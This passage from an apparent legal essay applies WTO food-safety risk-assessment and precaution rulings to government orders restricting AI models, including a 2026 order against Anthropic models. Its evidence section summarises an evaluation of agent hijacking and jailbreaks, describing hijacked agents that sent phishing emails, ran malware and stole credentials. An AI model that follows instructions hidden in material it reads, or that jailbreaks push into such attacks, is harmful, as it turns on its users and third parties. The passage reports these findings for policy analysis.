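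However, the IATP notes in a separate article that the panel only recommended that Mexico carry out a risk assessment to support its measures. Mexico could then have tried again with better evidence. Instead, it announced on 6 February 2025 that it would withdraw the restrictions. The IATP mentions enormous trade pressure at the time. The United States had sold Mexico $5.6 billion of corn in 2024, more than to any other country.

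### An assessment for an AI model

These rulings translate fairly directly into a list of what a government should have to set out before, or at least soon after, it restricts an AI model:

- The harm. "Cyber risk" is too general, much as "cancer from hormones" was. The government should say what would be damaged and how badly, for example hospital networks that criminals lock until someone pays.
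- The pathway. It should trace the steps from a user's request to the damage, and say which of them the model makes easier. If the model only finds a flaw, somebody still has to write the attack, get into the network and avoid detection.
- The actors. Teenagers, criminal gangs and intelligence agencies have different skills, and a model that transforms what the first group can do may add little for the last.
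- The marginal risk, worked out separately for each of these actors.
- The effect of safeguards. Misuse counts, as it did for hormones, but the government should estimate how often people would get past the safeguards and what they would obtain.
- The alternatives. It should compare the risk under a ban with the risk under milder measures, such as a better filter or access for verified users only.

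A hypothetical example shows why the last three matter. Suppose criminals using existing tools would carry out 40 serious ransomware attacks on hospitals next year. A new model without safeguards would lead to six more, so its marginal risk is six attacks. If safeguards prevent four of the six, two remain. But hospital security teams would also use the model to repair their systems, preventing three attacks. General release would then result in 39 attacks, compared with 40 under a ban. If the government could limit access to the security teams, and no criminal gained access, the total would fall to 37. An official who looked only at the six extra attacks would choose the ban, which is the worst of the three options.

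Real assessors will rarely have such figures, but they can still say in words whether each effect is large or small and why they think so, as Australia was free to do for salmon.

An AI law would also have to choose between the treaty's two definitions. The food definition would let a government restrict a model after showing that it has the potential to cause a specific harm, while the pest definition would also require the government to judge how probable the harm is. The food definition suits a very severe harm whose probability no one can defensibly estimate. Investigators have plenty of past cases of ordinary fraud and hacking to learn from, so for those harms it seems reasonable to require an estimate of likelihood as well.

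### The list applied to two cases

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. Among other harms, CAISI examined agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

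CAISI's evaluation covers much of the list because it names a harm, traces a large part of the pathway, tests the safeguards and compares the DeepSeek models with others. The comparison is mixed, since a criminal would find the DeepSeek models more obedient but, according to CAISI, weaker at hacking tasks. The evaluation does not estimate who would attack, how often, or how much damage would follow outside a simulation, and it does not compare possible restrictions. CAISI was not making the case for a ban, so these omissions are not faults. A government would have most of the evidence it needed to keep DeepSeek agents off its own computers, but to justify forbidding the models to everybody it would need a good deal more, including evidence of what a ban achieves when people can download the models and run them at home.

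There is much less public evidence for the June 2026 order. In his letter, Lutnick reportedly named the actors but didn't say what they would do with the models. The known pathway to harm goes no further than one demonstration of an exploit. The only published test of marginal risk is Anthropic's own, and it came after the order. No public evidence shows that anyone had compared the licence requirement before 12 June with the options the government later accepted: a list of approved users for Mythos 5 and a stricter filter for Fable 5.

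The government's best answer would be the official's argument that no other model on the market was as capable. But that argument is general, like the cancer agency's work on hormones. It concerns the model's abilities, whereas the public could use Fable 5 only with its safeguards in place. The government might also cite Anthropic's warnings about Mythos, since *EC – Hormones* lets a government rely on others' assessments. The Appellate Body mentioned other governments and international organisations, not companies, but an AI law could include companies. Anthropic's warnings would help the government more with Mythos 5 than with Fable 5, which Anthropic released because of its safeguards.

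The order would fail this test based on what is public, and it would fail clearly for Fable 5. The department may hold a classified assessment that fills the gaps, but an undisclosed assessment does not help a government under the trade rules, as the EU found with the evidence behind the Pimenta Report.

### Harms without a stable pathway

Critics can fairly object that these requirements suit plant pests and diseases better than AI models. Scientists had studied fire blight for 200 years before the WTO case, whereas a model may be obsolete before anyone has finished studying it. People who misuse AI also deliberately change their methods when someone blocks them, which a bacterium cannot do, and users keep finding abilities in a model that its developer missed. If a government has to describe the pathway to harm in detail, it may be able to restrict only the harms that have already happened.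 MGA is an uncomfortable precedent, because the ban on it failed when hardly any evidence about it was available.

Trade law has never limited risk assessment to natural hazards such as bacteria, and an assessment can also cover harms that depend on human conduct. In *EC – Hormones*, the danger from misuse depended on careless farmers, dishonest dealers and overstretched inspectors, and the Appellate Body still thought that assessors could examine it. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* argues, against some other scholars, that the Appellate Body has handled these disputes rather sensitively. A government also does not need to predict a particular attack. Most ways of using a model to break into a hospital's computer systems share a few steps, and testers can measure whether the model helps with each step without knowing which hospital will be attacked or by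 whom. Where there is too little evidence for an assessment, the SPS Agreement separately allows provisional measures.

The answer works well for hacking, fraud and most other misuse by people. It is weaker for harms that nobody can yet break down into steps, such as a model acting on its own in a way its developer did not foresee. An assessor could say that such harm is possible, but Australia's experience suggests that this is not enough. Inventing a probability would be worse. The food definition fits these harms better because it requires only the potential for harm, but the government would still have to explain how this particular model could cause it. If the government can say only that no one has proved the model safe, it is relying on the theoretical uncertainty that the Appellate Body ruled out.

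## How well a restriction must fit the assessment

A government can produce an excellent risk assessment and then impose a restriction that has little to do with it. Suppose it finds that a model gives skilled criminals slightly more help than they already had, and responds by forbidding the model to everyone. Critics would probably call this disproportionate, but that word covers several different complaints. The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* separates them into four rules:

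1. The scientific evidence must support the measure (Articles 2.2 and 5.1).
2. The government chooses its own level of protection, which can be zero risk (Annex A, paragraph 5).
3. The government must not make arbitrary distinctions between comparable risks (Article 5.5).
4. The measure must not restrict trade more than the chosen level of protection requires, if a reasonable alternative exists (Article 5.6).

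A measure can satisfy one rule and break another. For example, a ban may be based on sound evidence but still restrict more than necessary because a filter would have worked just as well.

### Evidence that supports the measure

In *EC – Hormones*, which Weiler and colleagues reprint, the Appellate Body read Articles 2.2 and 5.1 together and concluded that a measure must have a "rational relationship" to the risk assessment, whose results must "reasonably support" it. The panel had thought that several of the EU's scientific reports met the minimum requirements for a risk assessment, but those reports concluded that the hormones were safe, so they did not support a ban.

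An AI regulator could make a less obvious version of this mistake. If tests show that a model helps novices write convincing phishing emails, that supports filtering such requests, but not stopping hospitals from using the model to summarise medical records.

The rule does not require scientific consensus. The Appellate Body accepted that an assessment can set out both mainstream and dissenting scientific views. Governments usually follow the mainstream view, but they may also act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources". The case for doing so is stronger when the risk threatens lives and seems imminent. Disagreement among qualified scientists who have studied the issue can also indicate that the science is uncertain.

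Letting states rely on dissenting scientists matters a great deal for AI, where serious researchers disagree about almost every large risk. It also creates a problem, because a government that wants to ban something can nearly always find an expert who agrees. The main limit is that the dissenting scientists must have investigated the particular issue, which is why Dr Lucier's cancer estimate could not justify the hormone ban. By the same logic, a famous researcher's general warning about AI would not justify banning a model she had never tested. A finding of serious danger by a small team that had tested the model might be enough, even if most of the field disagreed.

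### The choice of a level of protection

In *Australia – Salmon* the Appellate Body called the level of protection a "prerogative" of the government concerned. A tribunal may not replace that level with one it finds more sensible. Article 5.4 adds only that governments "should" consider the aim of minimising harm to trade when they set the level.

The WTO report on that appeal describes the level of protection as an objective and the measure as an instrument for achieving it, so the government has to settle the level first. The panel had instead inferred the level from the measure. Australia had said it wanted to reduce the risk to "very low levels" without insisting on zero, yet its import ban aimed at zero. If tribunals always inferred the level from the measure, every ban would imply zero tolerance, and no milder measure could ever be sufficient.

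The Appellate Body found that the treaty implicitly requires governments to define their level of protection clearly enough for others to judge whether an alternative would achieve it, although they need not use numbers. If a government does not define its level clearly enough, a panel may infer it from the measure the government adopted.

*Korea – Radionuclides* shows how much a government can gain by stating part of its level of protection in words rather than numbers. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, South Korea banned fish from parts of Japan and required extra tests for radioactive contamination. Japan proposed a milder alternative of testing food only for caesium and rejecting anything above 100 becquerels per kilogram. Korea's stated level of protection had three parts: radioactivity in food should stay at the levels found in the ordinary environment, it should be "as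 low as reasonably achievable", and consumers should receive a dose below 1 millisievert a year.

The panel concentrated on the numerical limit of 1 millisievert. It found that, by 2013 at the latest, Japan's alternative would have kept the dose below that limit even for a Korean who ate only Japanese food. Japan's own worst-case figure was 0.94 millisieverts. Before the accident, Japanese products had made up only 0.37 percent of the Korean food market. The panel therefore ruled that most of Korea's measures were more restrictive than necessary.

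In April 2019 the Appellate Body reversed these findings. According to the WTO report on the appeal, the panel had accepted all three parts of Korea's level of protection but tested Japan's proposal against only one of them. A dose can meet one part and fail another. For example, 0.9 millisieverts passes the numerical test, but if Korea could cheaply reduce the dose to 0.1, 0.9 is not as low as reasonably achievable.

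The Appellate Body corrected the panel's comparison without making its own, so the decision did not establish that Korea's ban was justified. The decision also left open whether "as low as reasonably achievable" is precise enough to count as a level of protection. One expert had told the panel that the phrase describes a process whose end point is hard to identify.

Governments need to be able to state the risk they accept from an AI model in words, because few could defend a specific number. Testers can check a model against a qualitative standard such as "No public model may give an untrained person substantial new help in attacking a hospital." A standard such as "AI must be safe" is too vague, because nobody could say whether a given filter achieves it.

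### Comparable risks

Under Article 5.5, a complaining government has to prove that the other government accepts different levels of risk in comparable situations, that the difference is arbitrary or unjustifiable, and that it results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The Appellate Body did not expect perfect consistency, because governments deal with risks one at a time as they come up.

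The salmon dispute is the clearest example of a government breaking this rule. Australia banned Canadian salmon to keep out fish diseases but admitted live ornamental fish and whole frozen herring for use as bait. The Appellate Body held that two situations are comparable if they share a risk of even one of the diseases. The evidence indicated that the ornamental fish and the bait posed at least as high a risk as the salmon, which makes sense because anglers put bait straight into the water.

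To prove that the difference was also a disguised restriction on trade, the panel relied on several signs, and the Appellate Body accepted five of them:

- the difference in treatment was arbitrary
- it was also large, with a complete ban on one side and imports, often without controls, on the other
- the ban did not rest on a proper risk assessment
- Australia's final report reversed the recommendation of the 1995 draft without explanation
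- Australia might not have controlled the movement of salmon within the country as strictly (the Appellate Body gave this little weight)

None of these signs was enough by itself, but the adjudicators could use them together to reach a conclusion about a hidden purpose without a confession or a leaked memo.

A government that restricts one AI model but not others with the same ability should explain why, but models with the same ability can pose different risks. Suppose two models score equally on a hacking test, but jailbreaks succeed in one attempt out of ten against the first and one out of a thousand against the second. The government has a good reason to restrict only the first, but it would need a different explanation for restricting only the second.

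A government may also have to treat models differently because it can recall some and not others. In *EC – Hormones* the panel thought it arbitrary to ban residues of added hormones while allowing unlimited natural hormones in foods such as eggs and broccoli. The Appellate Body called the comparison absurd, because removing natural hormones from the food supply would require a massive intervention in ordinary life. Open-weight models present a similar problem, because their developers publish the parameters and anyone can keep a copy. A government that cannot recall those copies does not necessarily act arbitrarily by restricting a model on a company's servers. But the restriction will achieve less, because criminals can switch to the open-weight model.

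The requirement to show discrimination or a disguised trade restriction would need adapting for AI. Under an AI law, the test could instead be whether the government had singled out a developer for reasons unrelated to risk, such as punishing a critic or helping a competitor. Mixed motives would still be a problem. *Evolving WTO Law Concerning Health, Safety and Environmental Measures* (Orellana, 2009) points out that one measure can have both legitimate and illegitimate aims. It may then be impossible to remove the protectionist part without weakening the state's ability to deal with the real risk.

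A common scale would make inconsistency easier to detect. Anthropic is drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. If a government ordered one model offline over a low-scoring jailbreak but ignored higher-scoring ones elsewhere, it would struggle to justify the difference. But the companies a scale would apply to should not be the only ones to write it.

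### Less restrictive alternatives

A measure violates Article 5.6 only if an alternative is reasonably available, achieves the regulating government's level of protection, and is significantly less restrictive. The complaining government has to establish all three.

Australia's failure to compare the milder options helped Canada win under Article 5.1, but perversely it also helped Australia avoid a finding against it under Article 5.6. The Appellate Body made no finding under that article because it could not tell whether any of those options would achieve Australia's level of protection. An AI law that put the whole burden of proof on developers would risk the same result, since a regulator could protect its ban by never studying the alternatives. It would be better to make the government show that it had considered the obvious ones.

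In the ransomware example from the previous section, the new model would lead to two extra attacks a year with its existing safeguards and six without them. Suppose the government accepts at most one. The existing safeguards are not good enough, but a stricter filter that prevented five of the six attacks would be. If the developer can build that filter, a ban is more restrictive than necessary. If the government accepts no extra attacks, the filter is not good enough either. Even then, a complete ban would be more restrictive than necessary if limiting access to hospital security teams kept every criminal out.

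### The June 2026 order under the four rules

The public record gives a fairly clear answer only on alternatives, and only for Mythos 5.

The order appears poorly matched to the jailbreak that preceded it. It restricted only foreign nationals, though an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. A gap in Fable 5's safeguards is also weak evidence about Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

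The order fits better with the fear of foreign military intelligence that Lutnick cited. But it covered citizens of every foreign country, including allies, and Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The government might answer that spies can work through people in friendly countries. It may also have had good evidence that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Without seeing that evidence, outsiders can say only that the published facts don't support such a broad order.

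The government never stated its level of protection. Lutnick called the risk unacceptable without saying how much risk would be acceptable. When he restored access, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but that does not define a level either. The total ban on foreign users suggests that the government accepted almost no risk on 12 June. By 30 June it accepted a filter that Anthropic describes as slightly imperfect, so it was willing to accept some risk by then.

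The public record is not enough to tell whether the order was consistent. According to Anthropic, other public models could find the same minor, already known flaws without a jailbreak. That is enough to make the models comparable, much as one shared disease was enough to make the fish comparable. It does not show that the other models were as dangerous overall, and the official who defended the order said they were not. The request to delay GPT-5.6 suggests that the government was applying a similar standard to OpenAI, at least for new models. To judge consistency, outsiders would need to see the government's comparison of the models, if it made one, and evidence about whether the Pentagon dispute influenced the decision.

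Anthropic already limited Mythos 5 to a list of partners on 12 June. As an alternative to the order, the government could have reviewed that list and removed any partner it distrusted, which is roughly what it did two weeks later. Unless the government has secret evidence that the list had failed, the order was probably more restrictive than necessary for Mythos 5.

The Fable 5 case is harder because the improved filter did not exist on 12 June, so it was not yet a reasonably available alternative. The realistic choice was between suspending the model and leaving it online while Anthropic worked on a fix. Whether leaving it online was safe enough depends on the level of protection sought, which nobody stated.

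### Declaring zero tolerance

A government that is allowed to refuse all risk seems able to make the assessment requirement ineffective. It could announce zero tolerance for AI-assisted hacking, find that a model could help with one attack, and ban it. The assessment would support the ban, because the risk is real and the treaty sets no minimum size of risk. No filter would be an adequate alternative, because every filter sometimes fails. The government may not even need to announce zero tolerance, since a tribunal can infer it from the ban if the government's stated level of acceptable risk is too vague.

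The consistency rule is the main defence against a government that declares zero tolerance for a risk. A government that accepts no hacking risk from one model has to explain why it accepts some from other models, and perhaps from the ordinary hacking tools that security testers use. If Anthropic is right that no model fully resists jailbreaks, a government that applied zero tolerance consistently would have to restrict nearly every capable model on the market, including those its own agencies use. Few governments would want to do that, and exempting the models they favour would give critics evidence of inconsistency. Australia could not have rescued its salmon ban by declaring zero tolerance for fish disease, because it would then have had to explain why it allowed imports of bait fish that could also carry disease.

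A government can comply with the rule by restricting everything, so the rule protects developers from arbitrary treatment but not from a government that is sincerely and uniformly cautious. That seems right, because how much risk to accept is a political choice. Zero tolerance can also be reasonable for a narrow and terrible harm. A government could, for example, refuse to allow any model that gives untrained people a workable route to a pandemic virus, and apply that standard to every developer without shutting down the industry.

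A government could also evade the requirement by stating its level of protection vaguely. If its stated aim is to keep AI risk "as low as reasonably achievable", it can reject any proposed fix by claiming that a better one is possible, and *Korea – Radionuclides* did not settle whether that is allowed. However, the Appellate Body said that panels should normally give weight to a government's account of its level of protection, particularly when the government specified it precisely and before adopting the measure. An AI law could go further and require governments to publish their level of protection for each kind of harm before officials know which company's model will be the first to breach it.

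## Provisional restrictions when the evidence is insufficient

Officials sometimes have good reason to worry about a model that nobody has studied well enough for a proper risk assessment. If they have to wait for one, the model may cause harm in the meantime. But a government has little reason to find out more if ignorance alone can justify a ban. The SPS Agreement deals with this problem by letting governments take provisional measures on incomplete evidence, as long as they then look for the evidence that is missing.

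### Weak and strong precaution

Provisional measures are one form of the precautionary principle, which emerged in the 1980s and spread mainly through environmental law. Under the weak version of the principle, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. A government can accept this and still decide that a particular risk is not worth the cost of preventing it.

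The strong version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature provides that "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report studies showing that this would not endanger people or marine life. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites this treaty as an example and calls for a similar burden on AI developers, though it accepts that the strong version does not yet have enough international support.

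The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that the principle is paralysing because precaution against one danger usually creates others. As in the ransomware example, a ban on a model that finds software flaws also takes it from hospital security teams, and nobody can prove that the hospitals will be safe without it. A government that applied the strong version evenly could therefore neither allow the model nor ban it.

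Sunstein still accepts precaution against catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. He thinks a large margin of safety makes sense in those cases, as long as regulators choose the cheapest way to achieve it.

The weak version avoids the paralysis, but it does not specify how much evidence a government needs to act or how long it may keep acting without more evidence. Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement is more specific on both points.

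### The four conditions of Article 5.7

*Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999) concerned American fruit and nuts that exporters fumigated to kill codling moth, a pest Japan wanted to keep out. Japan required exporters to prove separately for each variety that the treatment worked, so proof for one kind of apple did not count for another. When the United States complained, Japan argued that its rule was at least a valid provisional measure.

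The WTO report on the appeal lists four conditions for such a measure:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective risk assessment.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A government has to meet all four. Japan suggested that meeting the first two excused it from the ordinary evidence rules, but the Appellate Body disagreed and upheld the panel's finding that Japan had failed the other two. Japan had collected some information, but none of it addressed whether differences between varieties changed how well the fumigation worked. The panel also found that the missing evidence would have been relatively easy to get, and Japan had not reviewed its rule in the years since the Agreement took effect.

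One of the panel's experts, Dr Ducom, thought that neither side had the science to support its position. A few experiments showed differences between varieties and many others did not, but he said that extending the American results to every variety was closer to intuition than to science. He regretted that nobody had set up a research programme to settle the question. The third condition is meant to prevent this kind of stalemate.

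The treaty sets no deadline for the review. A reasonable period depends on the measure and on how hard the information is to obtain. The government must also look for evidence, but it doesn't have to guarantee that it will find any.

The Appellate Body has said that the precautionary principle "finds reflection" in Article 5.7 but does not excuse measures that break the treaty's other rules. Prévost (2005) concludes that the rulings up to *Japan – Apples* confined the principle almost entirely to this article. The principle's effect therefore depends heavily on what "insufficient" means there.

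### Insufficient evidence and uncertain evidence

In *Japan – Apples*, Japan argued that Article 5.7 should cover "unresolved uncertainty", meaning questions that remain open despite extensive research. In its report, the Appellate Body rejected this argument and held that evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, whether in numbers or in words. Uncertainty differs from insufficient evidence because assessors can often describe a risk adequately while some questions about it remain open. The evidence on fire blight, the plant disease at issue, was plentiful, and the experts trusted it.

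Evidence can be insufficient even after a hundred studies of a question, if none of them gives a reliable answer. This may often be the case with AI. There may be many test results for a model but no good way to tell what they imply about real attacks.

Damien Neven and Joseph Weiler question the result in their commentary *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples*. They distinguish risk, where people can estimate probabilities, from ambiguity, where competing theories make that difficult. They argue that Article 5.7 is well suited to ambiguity and that the evidence on at least one issue in the apples dispute was ambiguous. The parties also agreed that nobody knew exactly how fire blight had crossed the Pacific, though the adjudicators apparently thought this irrelevant.

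*EC – Biotech* (2006) concerned a different use of provisional measures. Some EU member states had banned several genetically modified crops that the EU's own bodies had already assessed and found safe enough to approve. According to InforMEA, a UN-backed database of environmental law, the panel found no indication that the evidence was insufficient for a risk assessment. The bans therefore had to meet the ordinary rules, and they failed. By the same reasoning, if CAISI had properly assessed a model and cleared it, Florida could not provisionally ban the model just because state officials were still worried.

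*Whither Science in WTO Dispute Settlement* (2008) criticises this approach for leaving little room for precaution and for being unsuited to new technologies about which people have little background knowledge. Vecchione makes a related complaint in *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?*, pointing out that a government defending a provisional measure has to prove that proof is lacking. This requirement is more workable if the government can name a specific gap that others can check, such as that no one has tested the model with its safeguards removed.

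### New evidence against an old assessment

An assessment can also go out of date, and assessments of AI models do so quickly. *US/Canada – Continued Suspension* (2008), the sequel to the hormones dispute, is the main authority on this. After losing in 1998, the EU commissioned new research. In 2003 it permanently banned meat treated with one hormone, oestradiol, and provisionally banned meat treated with the other five, including MGA. By the time of the appeal, a joint expert committee of two UN agencies had assessed all six.

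One of the EU's arguments was that residues in meat might matter more to children before puberty, because more sensitive methods had found that their bodies produce less oestradiol than scientists had thought. The panel was not persuaded, because nobody had yet validated the methods and the data did not cover the five provisionally banned hormones. It also held that where good assessments already existed, a government needed a "critical mass" of new evidence that called into question the "fundamental precepts of previous knowledge". The WTO Appellate Body quotes this demanding test in its report.

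The WTO Appellate Body rejected that test as too inflexible. Small advances in knowledge do not make old evidence insufficient, but a government does not have to wait for a scientific revolution. It may act provisionally when new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on whether the existing evidence still permits an objective assessment. Scientific controversy alone is not enough, nor is the possibility of further research, since more research is always possible.

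The Appellate Body also held that even a provisional measure requires some evidence of a risk. A government should be able to identify the gaps in the evidence and the steps it will take to fill them. Adjudicators should take any emergency into account when judging its efforts.

The Appellate Body could not complete its analysis, so it did not decide whether the EU's provisional ban was lawful. The Appellate Body's test would suit AI better than the panel's. Suppose an agency clears a model in March, and in June a competent team shows that users can combine it with a new tool to carry out attacks that the March tests did not cover. That result alone could justify a short suspension while the agency repeats its assessment.

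### Pfizer and the EU courts

In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. It feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related human medicines useless. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, challenged the ban in the EU courts.

In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that a purely hypothetical risk, based on conjecture, cannot justify a precautionary measure. But the institutions do not have to prove that the risk is real, as long as the scientific data available at the time adequately support their concern.

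The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that this use of virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health. The court held that the institutions could depart from that advice, because the committee only advises and they carry the political responsibility. If they did, they had to give specific reasons of at least the same scientific standard as the committee's opinion.

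Later EU judgments that Druzin and colleagues collect allow precaution when studies are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise, provided the measure is objective and does not discriminate. This standard is broader than Article 5.7, so Japan's argument about unresolved uncertainty might have done better before EU judges.

*Pfizer* would be a useful model where a government has its own technical body. According to Anthropic, CAISI found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. If CAISI had given that finding as formal advice before the June 2026 order, the Commerce Secretary could still have suspended the model. But under the *Pfizer* rule he would have had to explain in technical terms what CAISI had missed, not just say that he disagreed or that the risk was unacceptable.

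### Terms for a provisional AI order

A provisional order against an AI model could draw on both bodies of law. It should contain at least:

1. Written grounds. The government names the suspected harm, summarises the evidence for it, and lists what it does not yet know. If its own technical advisers disagree with the order, it answers them.
2. A defined scope. The order states which uses and users it covers and why a narrower restriction would not be enough for now.
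3. Tests. The order says who will run which tests, and what results would lead the government to lift the restriction or seek a permanent one.
4. An expiry date. The order lapses unless the government renews it, and a renewal has to rest on new results.
5. A review. Before the order expires, the government publishes its decision and reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

These terms are stricter than Article 5.7, which sets no expiry date and does not require a government to say in advance which results would change its decision. The extra strictness seems justified because a few months can be a large part of a model's commercial life, while a lost apple season is a smaller part of an orchard's.

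The June order came closer to meeting Article 5.7 in practice than in its published terms. Lutnick's letter applied until further notice and, as far as its published terms show, did not commit the government to tests or a review. Government testers still examined the changes to the safeguards, and the department withdrew the controls after eighteen days, which is roughly how a provisional measure should work. But Anthropic could not have known on 12 June that the order would last eighteen days instead of a year, and the published terms did not oblige the government to keep looking for evidence.

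### A hosted model

Suppose researchers report that a jailbreak gets a hosted model, one that runs only on its developer's servers, to write working attacks on hospital software. The agency reproduces the jailbreak in two days, then suspends public access for 21 days but lets hospital security teams keep using the model. In the first week, testers check how reliably the jailbreak works. In the second, they put the same requests to other public models, and in the third, they test the developer's improved filter. If the other models produce the same attacks just as easily, the agency lifts the suspension without waiting for the third week.

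If the suspension was a mistake, users lost access to the model for up to three weeks. If the danger was real, waiting for the full results would have given criminals up to three more weeks with the model, but the agency could still have suspended it afterwards. The agency should therefore normally reproduce the reported problem before it acts, though it might skip this step if an attack were already under way.

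Suspending a hosted model stops new misuse through the service, but it does not undo the effects of earlier use. Attack code that the model has already written stays with the people who asked for it, and a hospital cannot reverse the harm to a patient whose treatment a cyberattack delayed.

### An open-weight release

Suppose a different developer plans to publish the parameters of a similar model in ten days. Neither the government nor the developer can recall downloaded copies or force an improved filter onto them, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Testers therefore need to examine what the model can do without safeguards, and whether one particular jailbreak works hardly matters.

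If the government does not act before a model is released, it may not be able to act effectively at all. Before release, however, there are no reports of real misuse, because nobody outside the developer has had the model. If the government waits for strong evidence, that evidence could come too late to be useful.

A reasonable order might delay the release of a model's weights for 60 days on weaker evidence than would be needed to suspend a hosted model. Preliminary tests in which the model completed several difficult steps of an attack might be enough. The developer could offer a hosted version in the meantime, while testers compared the model, without its safeguards, with the best open-weight models already available. If it added little to what criminals could already download, its release would be irreversible but not very dangerous, and the delay should end.

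A delay is hardest to handle when it expires while the evidence is still unclear. The government must then choose between allowing a permanent release and renewing the order repeatedly, which in practice makes it a permanent ban. In *Continued Suspension*, the Appellate Body described insufficient evidence as a temporary state that lasts until the government obtains what is missing. That may be too optimistic for AI, since some questions could stay open for years. An AI law could allow one renewal and then require the government to produce an ordinary risk assessment, using the treaty's less demanding definition of risk assessment for food when the potential harm is very severe.

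### The case for a lower threshold

A government can end a delay at any time but cannot recall a model after its release, which strengthens the case for waiting. In *EC – Hormones*, the Appellate Body likewise told panels to bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act with precaution where people could suffer irreversible harm, such as death.

But waiting has this advantage only if the government learns something in the meantime. A 60-day delay during which nobody tests the model postpones the same decision. Irreversibility alone also does not justify a restriction, because every open-weight release is irreversible, even the release of a harmless model that identifies birds. The possible harm must also be severe, and the model must add to it.

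Delays harm some people who have done nothing risky. Outside researchers use open weights to study how models work and to find faults that developers miss. Small companies and universities can adapt an open model without depending on a large supplier's prices or permission. If governments delay open models more readily than hosted ones, they give companies that sell hosted access an advantage, and those companies may then lobby for longer delays.

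Some of these losses are irreversible too. The order's expiry does not restore a start-up that ran out of money during the delay, or research that a doctoral student had to abandon. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, contrasts AI's certain and substantial benefits with the lack of agreement that it poses existential risks. His point is stronger against long restrictions based on general fears than against a two-month delay based on a test of the particular model.

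Irreversibility justifies starting a short delay on weaker evidence, but not continuing the delay on such evidence. How much weaker the evidence can be depends on how the expected losses from acting compare with those from waiting.

### Whether international law requires precaution

Most of this law concerns what governments may do, but Druzin and colleagues argue that governments also have a duty to act against the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but in a 2022 survey that the article cites, more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The article argues that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, that it covers dangerous technologies as well as the environment, and that it can oblige states to act. It also connects the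 duty to act to the human right to life, which would let people enforce this duty through international courts and monitoring bodies.

The weakest premise may concern the legal status of the precautionary principle. In 2006 the WTO panel in *EC – Biotech* found that no international court or tribunal had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary international law, and declined to decide the question. In 2011, however, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, and in 2024 the tribunal said that states must apply a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. Both opinions concerned the sea, and the article itself cites a scholar who thinks the general principle is still restricted to the environment. The case for extending it to AI therefore rests as much on what the law should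 be as on what it is.

It is also uncertain whether the principle creates a duty. Under the Rio Declaration, governments should not use uncertainty as a reason for delay, which is not quite the same as requiring them to act. The article acknowledges a weaker reading, in which precaution only justifies restrictions that a government chooses to impose. The International Court of Justice said in 2010 that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the river treaty it was interpreting.

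The factual premise is easier to defend, but it needs more support than a survey. In 2011 the law-of-the-sea chamber asked whether there were "plausible indications of potential risks". Expert opinion can count as an indication, especially when the experts explain how the harm would happen. But a government cannot use the percentage of researchers who are worried to determine which models are dangerous or what to do about them.

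The cases in the article mostly require due diligence, meaning that states should investigate serious risks, take appropriate measures and cooperate with one another. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because Romania had failed to assess certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public about them. Even if every premise holds, the duty would not require a state to ban a particular model. A state could breach it by ignoring AI risks, or by restricting a model without ever finding out whether it was dangerous.

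## Arguments for and against demanding evidence first

Trade law shows that governments can tolerate a duty to produce evidence, but it doesn't settle whether they should accept one for AI. People were already debating that question two years before the order against Anthropic.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements from opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Zoe Lofgren and other Californian members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted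 governments to keep to existing rules until they understood the marginal risk.

The main academic statement of this position was *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen other researchers. They wanted a high standard of evidence for any "highly committal policy" and warned that major legislation may do more harm than good if lawmakers do not clearly understand the risks it is meant to address.

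These people were arguing about general laws, not about orders that take one company's model offline. Most of their arguments also apply to such orders, but the risk of favouritism is greater when an official can pick the company.

### The case for an evidence duty

The case has three premises: restrictions are costly, officials can err or play favourites, and a written assessment exposes both failings.

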